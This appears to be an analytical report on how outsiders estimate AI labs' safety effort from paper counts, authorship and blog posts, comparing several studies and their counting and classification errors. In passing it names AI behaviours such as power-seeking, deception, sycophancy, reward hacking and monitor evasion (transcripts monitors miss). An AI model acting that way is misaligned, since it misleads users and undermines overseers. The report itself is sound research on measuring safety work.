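# What publication, authorship and hiring records reveal about how much effort AI labs put into safety

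## What is safety effort, and why do outsiders have to estimate it?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These AI labs hire researchers and engineers and buy or rent enormous amounts of computing power (compute). They use most of their staff time and compute to make AI systems more capable and to serve customers. They use some of it for safety work, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, training it to refuse harmful requests, and studying its inner workings for signs of goals that nobody intended. In this report, safety effort means the staff time, compute and money a lab spends on such work.

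Labs seldom say how large this effort is. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, starts from the premise that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". In it the company estimated that safety used about 6% of its research compute for one week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Disclosure in general has been getting worse. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they reveal about their models. Its average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then dropped to 40 in 2025, with compute among the major gaps, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

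Asking the labs directly has had mixed results. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed nine of them for its 2026 report. Five replied; Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute's earlier *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists 20 to 30 technical full-time equivalents on the safety teams of Z.ai, a Chinese lab. (A full-time equivalent, or FTE, is one full-time worker or several part-timers whose hours add up to the same amount.) But the teams prefer not to disclose their mission and scope.

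### Inputs and outputs

The inputs to safety work are time, compute and money. The outputs include papers, which are most of what outsiders see, and tools a lab builds for its own use, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons or a set of tests that every new model has to pass.

Two labs can put the same effort into safety and publish very different numbers of papers. If each has 50 safety researchers, but a public paper takes two researchers working for a year at the first lab and ten at the second, the first will publish 25 papers a year and the second 5. Their publication rates, meaning the number of public papers that one unit of a given kind of effort produces, differ by a factor of five.

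The rates may be so far apart because labs have reasons not to publish some of their safety work. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and also considered why other work stays unpublished. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so publishing it may help competitors, and foreign governments can read it too. Attackers can study a published defense to learn how to beat it. Other reasons are mundane, such as not wanting to write a paper.

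These reasons don't apply equally to all safety work. Delaney and colleagues see relatively few problems with publishing research on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to turn a model's internal numbers into concepts people can understand, while some research on resisting attacks is safer to keep in-house. A lab that spends its safety budget on interpretability will therefore tend to look more committed than one that spends the same amount on making its models resistant to attacks.

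Publication rates can also change within one lab. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that leading companies and universities published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. They point to press reports that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons, and to its shift from a pure research lab toward building the Gemini models. Either would lower the paper count even if the amount of safety research stayed the same.

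Most people who ask about a lab's priorities want to know its true safety share, the fraction of its whole research effort that goes to safety. But they can calculate only its observed safety share, the fraction of its public papers or posts that somebody has classified as safety work. The two match only if the lab publishes safety research at the same rate as its other research, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

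Papers are an even poorer guide to how much compute a lab uses for safety work. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A lab could move one percent of that, close to $100 million, into or out of safety work without changing the author list of any paper.

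### What counts as safety

Suppose a lab did open its books. An outsider would still have to decide which lines to add up.

The narrowest common definition of safety effort covers only alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Delaney and colleagues use a broader category, "safe AI development," for technical research toward systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. This includes tests for dangerous capabilities and methods for making a model forget dangerous skills. It excludes fixes for systems already in use, technical measures against model theft, and the use of AI to protect the wider world, for example by strengthening cybersecurity.

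Strauss and colleagues use a much broader definition. They count technical and policy research, covering models both before and after release, if it identifies or reduces harms or makes models more reliable. Their eight categories include ethics and bias, privacy and security, and policy and governance, as well as alignment, interpretability and testing. A paper on racial bias in a hiring tool would fit their definition but probably not Delaney's.

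Security work is particularly hard to classify. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign as one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, separates it from safety. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, one commitment covers safety measures such as filtering training data and monitoring a model's outputs, and another covers protecting the model and its physical infrastructure from theft and unauthorized access. Whether a lab's security engineers count toward its safety headcount depends on whether the person counting makes the same separation.

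Some work serves both safety and capabilities. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, and training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the kinds of answers they preferred more likely. Researchers first developed the method as a safety technique, and it helps stop chatbots from giving offensive answers. It also makes them better at doing what users ask, which is a large part of what customers pay for. Delaney and colleagues say that no clear boundary separates safety research from capabilities research.

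Better ways of using human feedback make up the largest category in Delaney and colleagues' collection, 31 of the 80 papers. Dean and Larsen (2026), who propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that labs regularly publish how they use their compute, count anything that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. Under that rule, much of the human-feedback research would count as capabilities work. Each definition suits its purpose. Delaney and colleagues wanted to map the safety research that companies do, while Dean and Larsen want to verify a slowdown in AI development, and a generous definition of safety would give labs an easy way to cheat. Dean and Larsen concede that a crisp definition is hard to give.

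Dean and Larsen's made-up example of a disclosure shows that counting one more category as safety can double a lab's reported safety effort. The lab uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for research with minimal effects on capabilities, and another 4% for classifiers that check for misuse. Most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. The lab would report 4% for safety if it counted only the research, or 8% if it also counted the classifiers.

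### Who wants the number

Funders are one audience for estimates of safety effort. A foundation or government agency that ignores what the companies already do may pay for research that duplicates theirs, as Delaney and colleagues point out. Funders may also prefer to back approaches that the companies neglect, so a breakdown by topic is more useful to them than a total.

A researcher with a job offer from a safety team would also like to know whether the team has the staff and compute to do the work the recruiter describes. Delaney and colleagues suggest that a good reputation for safety probably helps a company attract talent. If so, labs have a reason to publish the safety work that makes them look good, which is another reason their papers may not reflect how much effort they put into safety.

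Regulators need to know whether a company has committed enough resources to keep its promises. Signatories of the EU code agree to give the people responsible for managing severe risks appropriate human, financial and computational resources, but the code sets no minimum share. It requires companies to describe, in a report to the EU's AI Office, the resources they give their internal model evaluation teams, so officials may learn something about one part of safety effort that the public doesn't. The European Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

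The best-known proposal for a minimum share of AI R&D spending on safety is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. The paper calls on major tech companies and public funders to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to a list of research problems and to "ensuring AI safety and ethical use."

The wording matters for checking whether a lab complies. The one-third is a share of research and development money, so the cost of serving customers doesn't count. Safety is defined broadly and includes interpretability, honest AI, reducing bias, testing for dangerous capabilities and defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks. The authors also describe one-third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities," which is a little puzzling. A lab that gave a third of its R&D budget to safety and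 the rest to capabilities would be spending twice as much on capabilities. The two amounts are equal only if another third goes to work that is neither safety nor capabilities.

Other versions of the demand differ in ways that would change the answer. When an earlier version of the paper came out in October 2023, Insurance Journal (2023) described it as a call on AI companies and governments. The same month, scientists meeting near Oxford asked leading AI developers to commit at least a third of their R&D spending to safety, without mentioning ethical use (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023). The press release for the *Science* article, reproduced in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, refers to at least one-third of "their budgets," without the words "AI R&D." For a company like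 Google, which has many other businesses, that would be a far larger sum.

The evidence cited for the target also differs in kind from the target itself. To show how little goes to safety, Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications are about it. That estimate covers the output of a whole field, while the target concerns inputs at particular companies and funders, so nobody can subtract one from the other to find out how far a given lab has to go.

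By 2026 the discussion had partly moved from money to compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes minimum shares of compute for transparent safety research and for customers. Gan, an economist, models where extra safety compute should come from. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, the model's baseline budget lowers it to 51% by taking compute from customers and spending it on safety early. These percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions. To apply any minimum share, a regulator would first have to know how a lab divides its compute today.

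### The records and how to count them

Without regular disclosure, outsiders estimate safety effort from metadata, meaning the facts recorded about a paper or a person other than the content of the work. They rely mostly on four kinds.

- Author lists name the people behind a paper and usually their employers. They connect research to a lab but give no hours.
- Contributor sections, which some papers and reports include, state who did which task. They can reveal people whose safety work would otherwise disappear into a long list of names.
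- Hiring records include job advertisements, job titles and the dates on which people join or leave. They can pick up staff who never publish.
- Citations count how often later papers refer to a piece of work. They track its influence on other researchers, which may have little to do with what it cost.

Even the simplest of these, the author list, needs a counting rule when people from different institutions write a paper together. Suppose a paper has four authors, two at OpenAI and two at a university. Full counting gives an institution one paper for each paper on which it has any author, so OpenAI and the university each get 1, and the paper is counted twice. Fractional counting gives each institution its share of the authors, so each gets 2/4, or 0.5. A lab's fractional total is the sum of its shares across all papers.

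Strauss and colleagues use the fractional method for both papers and citations, so if half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI and it had 100 citations, OpenAI would get 50. Every author counts equally, whether they led the project for a year or helped for an afternoon. An author with two employers is assigned to only one, with priority given to institutions in the study, so a company in the study gets full credit for a professor who works there part-time.

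Delaney and colleagues instead count a whole paper if it appears on a company's website or if its first author lists the company as an affiliation. The four-author paper would count as 1 for OpenAI if an OpenAI researcher was listed first, and as 0 if a university researcher was listed first and the paper wasn't on OpenAI's website.

In Strauss and colleagues' data, switching from full to fractional counting lowers the companies' count of safety and reliability papers from 383 to 255. The universities' count falls by more, from 795 to 438.

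## What share of a lab's publications is about safety?

Strauss and colleagues classed 16% of the combined generative AI papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as safety research, using their broad definition of safety. The papers date from January 2020 to March 2025 and cover systems that produce text, images and the like. For the six universities in the study, the share was 12%.

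Nobody has an equally solid figure for a single lab. The most direct attempt, Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its most surprising result is a clear fall in the safety share of research at Anthropic, which has the best reputation for safety of the three. Some of that fall may be due to which web pages Finke's program read.

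The safety papers alone are hard enough to count that several studies stop there, without counting a lab's other papers.

### Counting the safety papers

Delaney and colleagues found their 80 safety papers, dated January 2022 to July 2024, in two ways. They searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by hand, and they used a program they wrote to search arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, for titles with safety-related terms and a first author at one of the companies. They then read the titles and abstracts, reading further when they were unsure, and put each paper into the single category that fit best. They checked their choices with a language model.

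| Topic | What the research tries to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on human preferences, even where people struggle to judge the answers | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Turn a model's internal numbers into concepts people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Improve a model's worst behavior on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test whether a model has dangerous capabilities | 9 |
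| Power-seeking tendencies | Find out whether models seek power, and inhibit it | 3 |
| Honest AI | Get models to report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove a model's ability to do some dangerous tasks | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create simple examples of deception and similar behavior to study | 1 |
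| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting with each other | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a model can do even if it has bad goals | 0 |

The first version of the study included only 61 papers because a fault in the code had excluded relevant papers from arXiv. The corrected version, finished on September 25, 2024, included almost a third more. It's worth checking which version a quoted figure comes from, because Delaney and colleagues' summary on the website of their institute, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, still gave the old number a year later.

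Even the corrected numbers are out of date. For example, they show a zero for controlling untrusted AIs, but Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a method for testing such controls from June 2026 and a collection of transcripts that AI monitors fail to flag from May 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the newest count of this kind. It counts research relevant to extreme risks from January 2023 through May 2026, and leaves out capabilities research, papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) and documents that describe new models. Anthropic has 46 entries, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and Alibaba 4. The other four companies, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, have none.

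The number of safety papers per year rose at Anthropic, from 7 in 2023 to 11 in 2024 and 20 in 2025, and fell at Google DeepMind, from 13 to 11 to 9. OpenAI had 2, then 12, then 9. In the first five months of 2026, Anthropic added 8, Google DeepMind 7 and OpenAI 5. These numbers are so small that a few papers finished in January instead of December can create an apparent trend.

A company with no safety papers in this count may still do safety work. For example, Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its safety team has the equivalent of at least ten full-time technical staff, who work on preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and on other product safety.

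Most of the institute's data through July 2025 comes from Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices. In his *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, he says that he mostly ignores collaborations with outsiders, which can change the count a lot. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 count of papers at three big machine learning conferences, found that Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 safety papers but lead only 42 of them. Many of the other 65 presumably took some of the DeepMind researchers' time, but nobody outside can say how much.

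Stein-Perlman had also planned to have safety researchers score each paper for quality, but he gave up, largely because he expected trouble finding scorers. He thinks a smaller lab deserves more credit for the same amount of safety research, but that lab size is too hard to measure. So his list, like Delaney's, doesn't show what share of a lab's publications is about safety. A lab with 20 safety papers out of 25 looks the same as one with 20 out of 500.

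### Dividing by everything else

Strauss and colleagues counted the labs' publications on generative AI, whether or not they were about safety. They searched OpenAlex, an open database of research papers, for titles and abstracts with terms such as "language model," "GPT" or "transformer." For Anthropic and OpenAI, they added research papers and posts from the companies' websites. They left out product promotions and system cards, the documents a lab publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards.

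The "All Generative AI" row in the dataset summary probably leaves out the safety papers. It lists 6,104 academic and 2,157 corporate papers, or 8,261 in total, while the abstract gives 9,439 generative AI papers. The difference of 1,178 is exactly the number of safety papers.

The fractional counts support this. The same row lists 3,140 academic and 1,272 corporate papers. Adding the 438 and 255 safety papers gives 3,578 and 1,527, the totals the paper reports elsewhere for the two groups.

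| | Safety papers | Other generative AI papers | All | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, full counting | 383 | 2,157 | 2,540 | 15.1% |
| Companies, fractional counting | 255 | 1,272 | 1,527 | 16.7% |
| Universities, full counting | 795 | 6,104 | 6,899 | 11.5% |
| Universities, fractional counting | 438 | 3,140 | 3,578 | 12.2% |

The paper's figure for companies is 16%, which seems to have been rounded down. Reading the "All" row literally would give 255 out of 1,272, or 20%. The choice between full and fractional counting affects the share much less. Fractional counting gives far fewer papers, but it reduces safety papers and other papers by similar proportions.

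The corporate share mostly reflects Google's publications. Google and its DeepMind unit, which the study combines, account for 969 of the 1,527 corporate papers after fractional counting. OpenAI has 64 and Anthropic 62, so doubling or halving either company's safety share would not change the corporate average much.

Finke estimated the share separately for each lab. He wrote a program to collect 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. He gave the titles to Gemini Flash 3, a Google language model, and asked how likely each was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He counted an item as safety work if its probability of being about safety rounded to one. He then fitted a line with several bends to each lab's data to estimate how the share changed over time.

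The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell at Anthropic. Finke calls the Anthropic trend "very robust." He concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from around 2023, and that people judging Anthropic and OpenAI only by their current output might rank them equally.

That conclusion is stronger than the data can support. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so reclassifying one post would change a typical year's safety share by about 17 percentage points before any smoothing. The labs' 90% confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap.

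Finke acknowledges other problems and says the biggest is that his method counts every item equally, although the items mean quite different things at the three companies. A paper gets onto Google DeepMind's index more easily than a post gets onto a company's front page, and OpenAI seems to be more selective about posts than Anthropic. He also suggests a harmless explanation for Anthropic's fall: safety research may have kept its share of the work while product teams, such as the one behind the coding tool Claude Code, posted more.

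The Future of Life Institute figures fit that explanation. Anthropic's safety papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, so a falling share would mean its other posts grew even faster. A company that launches many products will write many posts about them, and safety's share of its posts will drop even if no one leaves the safety team.

Google DeepMind has the opposite problem, a total inflated by research that has little to do with chatbots. Its index includes a lot of natural science, which companies can publish without helping competitors build better language models. They publish much less of their work on making language models more capable. From 2023 to 2025 the institute counted 33 safety papers from Google DeepMind and 38 from Anthropic. Dividing by Finke's totals, 233 papers for Google DeepMind and 86 posts for Anthropic, gives 14% and 44%. These are not proper estimates, since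 the two sources don't list the same documents and Anthropic's posts go back to 2021. But nearly all of the difference between the percentages comes from the totals. If, for illustration, 100 of the 233 papers were natural science, leaving them out would raise Google DeepMind's figure from 14% to 25%.

Strauss and colleagues' search terms exclude much of this science, because a paper on proteins is counted only if its title or abstract uses a term like "transformer." The remaining papers are the better denominator for judging a lab's priorities in building advanced AI.

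### Where the counters looked

OpenAlex contained no Anthropic papers when Strauss and colleagues used it. Adding material from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites filled this gap, but it meant that a research post on Anthropic's website could count while a similar post on Google's could not. Some of the added records came from Delaney and colleagues, who had searched for safety papers, so the safety shares for Anthropic and OpenAI may be a little too high.

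The data also seems to lack one of the field's most influential papers, OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, and has only an earlier version without citations. Meta's figure is probably too low because nobody collected papers from its website by hand.

A reader who knew the interpretability field estimated that Delaney's search had missed about half of Google DeepMind's papers on the subject. Delaney and colleagues replied that those papers had no matching keyword in the title and no link on the company's website. They decided not to add them by hand because doing so for only one lab would have been unfair to the others. They had also let each company decide what counts as a paper, so they included Anthropic's "Circuit Updates," a series of informal research notes, because Anthropic called it a paper on its website. The 19 interpretability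 papers therefore probably overrepresent Anthropic relative to Google DeepMind.

Finke's count understates Anthropic's share of safety publications. His program read the company's main research page but not its separate alignment blog, the only place where many of its safety posts appear. With help from Anthropic's model Claude, a reader listed 15 missing posts, compared with 86 in Finke's whole Anthropic sample. They include a joint evaluation exercise with OpenAI and a study of how models can pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data. Several of the 15 date from 2025, so omitting them lowers the end of the curve and exaggerates the decline. It is unclear how much of the decline would remain if the blog were included. Finke agreed that he needed a second version, but his page still shows the January 2026 analysis.

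A new version would also have to account for OpenAI's alignment blog, which opened in December 2025. *Hello World*, its introductory post, says the blog will carry work that would otherwise have gone unpublished. In *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, a member of the alignment team writes that such work was often too short or informal for the main blog. A commenter on that announcement, who appears to work at Google DeepMind, says informal work there goes mostly to the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. A program that reads only official blogs and indexes will miss those posts.

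Lists that start from academic papers tend to miss these posts because of how they are compiled. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started from about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Claude pick out and read those it was confident were about safety. The resulting database has close to 4,000 papers, but it missed two from the website where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes.

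Conference proceedings leave out even more of what the labs do, and some topics barely appear in them. Of the 2,328 safety papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, nine are about controlling untrusted models and five are about model organisms.

### Errors in sorting

Even with a complete list of papers, somebody has to decide which ones are about safety. Strauss and colleagues first kept every paper whose title or abstract had at least one word from a long list that included "control," "evaluation" and "testing." Since most machine learning papers test something, this only cut the dataset by about half. A language model from OpenAI then rejected around two-thirds of what was left, so the final number depends heavily on the model's judgment. The paper identifies this model inconsistently, as o3-mini in the method description, GPT-4o-mini in a chart note and o4-mini in the appendix.

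The same study also offers a rough check on the sorting. The authors searched all their generative AI papers for words connected with particular risks. One search covered addictive or persuasive AI, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating). The model had classified only 38% of the papers it found as safety research. The figure was 55% for hallucinations and factual or coding errors. Some of the rejected papers were surely rejected correctly, since a paper can mention persuasion without being about its dangers. But 38% seems low, because the definition the authors gave the model explicitly includes persuasiveness, sycophancy and reward hacking.

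Finke's classifier had less information because it was given only titles. The title "Putting up Bumpers," from a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, doesn't indicate the post's subject. Under his rounding rule, if the model gives a title a 45% chance of being about safety, 35% capabilities and 20% something else, the title counts as not safety, even though safety is the most likely category.

Errors like these don't simply cancel out. Let s be the fraction of a lab's papers that are really about safety, h the fraction of those that the classifier recognizes, and f the fraction of the other papers that it wrongly accepts. Then

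reported share = s × h + (1 − s) × f

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 80% of a lab's safety papers as safety (h) and wrongly labels 5% of its other papers as safety (f). A lab whose real share is 10% would then get a reported share of 12.5%, and a lab at 50% would get 42.5%, so a real gap of 40 percentage points would shrink to 30. Such errors make labs look more alike than they are, at least if the classifier works equally well for each lab's papers. Researchers could correct for them by sorting a random sample by hand, estimating h and f from it, and calculating the real share as s = (reported share − f) / (h − f).

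No such correction can settle which papers count as safety research. Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2025) counts more than 300 papers on "AI responsibility and safety topics" for the company to date. The Future of Life Institute counts 24 safety papers from Google DeepMind for 2023 and 2024. Google's figure covers the whole company and more years, but a gap that size must also reflect different definitions of safety.

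The definition of safety also affects the conference count, which covers the whole field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* treats truthfulness and reliability as one class and ethics and fairness as another, both separate from safety. On that definition, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026. Strauss's 12% for universities is higher partly because it includes those other subjects and partly because it excludes machine learning research unrelated to generative AI.

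Of the five counts below, only Strauss's and Finke's divide a lab's safety output by the rest of its output.

| Count | Period | Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | January 2022 to July 2024 | Safety papers on three labs' websites or with a first author at one of them | None | 80 papers |
| Strauss and colleagues | January 2020 to March 2025 | Safety and reliability papers, by share of authors: 255 from five companies, 438 from six universities | Generative AI papers, by share of authors: 1,527 from the companies, 3,578 from the universities | 16% for companies, 12% for universities |
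| Finke | OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2021, Google DeepMind from 2023, all to 2025 | Items that a language model took to be about safety from the title | 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts, 233 Google DeepMind papers | Up at OpenAI, slightly up at Google DeepMind, down at Anthropic |
| Future of Life Institute | January 2023 to May 2026 | Research relevant to extreme risks, from nine companies | None | Anthropic 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9, Alibaba 4, others 0 |
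| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2019 to 2026, without the last conference of 2026 | 2,328 safety papers at three conferences, from any institution | All 55,794 accepted papers | 4.2% overall, 8.3% in 2026 |

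## Can unpublished work be inferred from published work?

Inferring a lab's unpublished work from its published work requires knowing how much more readily the lab publishes safety research than other research. Labs don't disclose this, and the plausible values vary so widely that the same publication record could come from a lab that puts half its effort into safety or from one that puts in 3%.

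### From the observed share to the true share

Suppose a lab does only safety and capabilities research and spends E researcher-years on the two together. Let t be its true safety share, a the number of public papers per researcher-year of safety work, and b the number per researcher-year of capabilities work. Then

safety papers = a × t × E

capabilities papers = b × (1 − t) × E

Dividing the safety papers by the capabilities papers removes E, which outsiders don't know:

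safety papers / capabilities papers = t / (1 − t) × a / b

The left side is the observed odds of safety work. Odds are another way to write a share: a share of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9, and a share of 50% means odds of 1. If o is the observed safety share and r is the ratio a/b, the formula becomes

o / (1 − o) = t / (1 − t) × r

So the observed odds equal the true odds times the ratio of the two publication rates. The corresponding share is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

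Suppose a lab has a true safety share of 10%, measured in researcher-years, and publishes ten times as many papers per researcher-year of safety work as of capabilities work. Its true odds are 1/9, and its observed odds are ten times that, or 10/9. Its observed share is the fraction of its papers that are about safety, which is 10/19, or about 53%.

Outsiders have to work backward from the published share to the true share. If half of a lab's papers are about safety, the observed odds are 1. With a ratio of 1, the true share is also 50%. With a ratio of 30, the true odds are 1/30 and the true share is about 3%. The table gives the true share for other combinations, starting with the 16% that Strauss and colleagues found for five companies combined.

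| Observed share | True share if r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 28% | 16% | 6% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 25% | 9% | 3% |
| 80% | 89% | 80% | 57% | 29% | 12% |

Secrecy only partly explains why a lab might publish more safety papers than capabilities papers per unit of effort. Suppose a safety paper takes two researcher-years and a capabilities result takes five, and the lab publishes all of its safety papers but only one in four of its capabilities results. It then publishes 0.5 safety papers per researcher-year of safety work and 0.05 capabilities papers per researcher-year of capabilities work, a ratio of 10. If it published everything, the ratio would still be 2.5. The ratio also depends on whether effort is measured in staff time or compute. Capabilities research probably uses more compute per paper than safety research does, and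 if so, the ratio is higher when effort is measured in compute.

Real labs also do research that is neither safety nor capabilities. Counting Google DeepMind's natural science papers raises the publication rate of its non-safety research and so lowers the ratio.

Two labs can still be compared if the ratio of observed odds to true odds is the same at both, because the ratio cancels out. If their observed shares are 50% and 20%, their observed odds are 1 and 1/4, and the first lab's true odds are four times the second's, whatever the common ratio is. But if the ratio is 10 at the first lab and 1 at the second, the true shares are 9% and 20%, and the ranking is reversed.

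### Trends without a change in effort

A lab's observed share can change steeply without the lab reassigning anyone. For example, a lab might have 20 safety researchers and 180 capabilities researchers, with each group publishing one paper a year for every two people. It publishes 10 safety papers and 90 capabilities papers, so its observed share is 10%. If management blocks half of the capabilities papers the next year, the share rises to 10 out of 55, or 18%. If it allows only nine capabilities papers the year after that, the share reaches 53%.

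A change in publication rules can also hide a real change in staffing. Suppose the lab now moves 20 people from capabilities to safety, which doubles safety's true share of researchers to 20%, but also starts reviewing safety papers more strictly. The 40 safety researchers publish one paper for every five people, or 8 papers. The 160 capabilities researchers, still under strict review, publish one for every 20 people, which is also 8. Safety's observed share of papers falls from 53% to 50%, even though the safety staff doubled that year.

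Counting only safety papers avoids the effects of rules about publishing capabilities papers, but not of rules about publishing safety papers. Even a delay can look like a change in effort. Suppose a lab finishes 24 safety papers a year, spread evenly, and in January starts holding each one back for six months. It will publish 12 that year and 24 the next. Someone who started counting in the first year would report that the lab's output had doubled.

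### What the labs hold back

Anthropic set out its early policy in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It divided its research into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" (new methods for training models to be helpful, honest and harmless) and "alignment science" (testing whether those methods work). It generally didn't publish the capabilities research because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress."

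In the extreme case, such a policy makes the observed share useless. A lab that publishes some safety research and no capabilities research has an observed share of 100%, whether its true share is 90% or 1%. Under Anthropic's policy, what the company publishes also depends heavily on how it classifies its research. It classified RLHF as alignment capabilities. If it had classified the same work as capabilities, the public would probably have seen less of it.

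By early 2024 the stated reason had changed. *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that Anthropic said it was still committed to publishing all of its safety research and held back capabilities findings for competitive purposes. People inside the company have described a looser practice. *On closed door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, quotes a lead researcher at Anthropic as saying that staff are "generally very free to publish things" but that teams weigh a result's usefulness against the work of writing it up. The post also reports that another prominent employee said in late 2023 that Anthropic publishes safety research even when this hurts it commercially, though not everything is published. For research on emerging risks, such as AI systems that do AI research by themselves, Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page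 says that the company shares "some" findings on its blogs, which is a weaker commitment than the 2024 statement.

The best evidence about Google DeepMind is a Financial Times report from April 2025. Seven current and former scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy meant to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo and a requirement to get several approvals, according to the summary of the report in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI.

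An embargo on strategic papers mostly delays capabilities work, so it should push the ratio up. But Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the scientists also said DeepMind held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A paper that exposes a model's weaknesses is often a safety paper, so this pushes the ratio down. It is unclear which effect is larger. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, confirmed in January 2026 that, because of commercial pressure, "some of those things can't be shared quite as openly anymore," as Albergotti (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*.

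OpenAI seems to have held back a lot of both its safety research and its other work. Albergotti's 2024 article describes it as releasing very little about its most advanced work. On safety, the clearest account comes from Calvin French-Owen, who spent just over a year there while it grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people (Willison 2025, *Reflections on OpenAI*). *On closed door AI safety research* notes that he wrote after leaving that much of the company's safety work remains unpublished. In the announcement of OpenAI's alignment blog, a member of the alignment team writes that when she joined in January 2025, she found more safety research than she had expected and that it "didn't really have a place to go."

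The blog gave OpenAI a place to publish this work in December 2025, which changed how often it publishes on safety. A rise in OpenAI's safety posts in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that its safety effort rose. If OpenAI uses the blog to publish a backlog, some of the work behind the new posts was done before the blog opened.

Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models could publish, citing worries about trade secrets, according to a Reuters investigation summarized in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Strauss and colleagues point out that academic partnerships typically require corporate approval before publication. Counts that include joint papers therefore partly reflect which papers the companies approved.

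The ratio can't be calculated from this evidence. For research on language models, it is probably above 1 at all three labs, because they have strong commercial reasons to hide how they improve their models and weaker reasons to hide most safety work. I would be surprised by a ratio of 1 at Anthropic, given its policy, but 5 and 50 both seem possible.

Publishing habits also differ between countries, which adds to the uncertainty. Firms based in China consistently publish more papers than firms based in the United States, according to a news story in *Science* quoted by the blog Roughly Daily. If a Chinese lab publishes its capabilities research freely and an American lab withholds its own, safety will make up a smaller share of the Chinese lab's published work, even if both put the same effort into safety.

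### Why a company publishes at all

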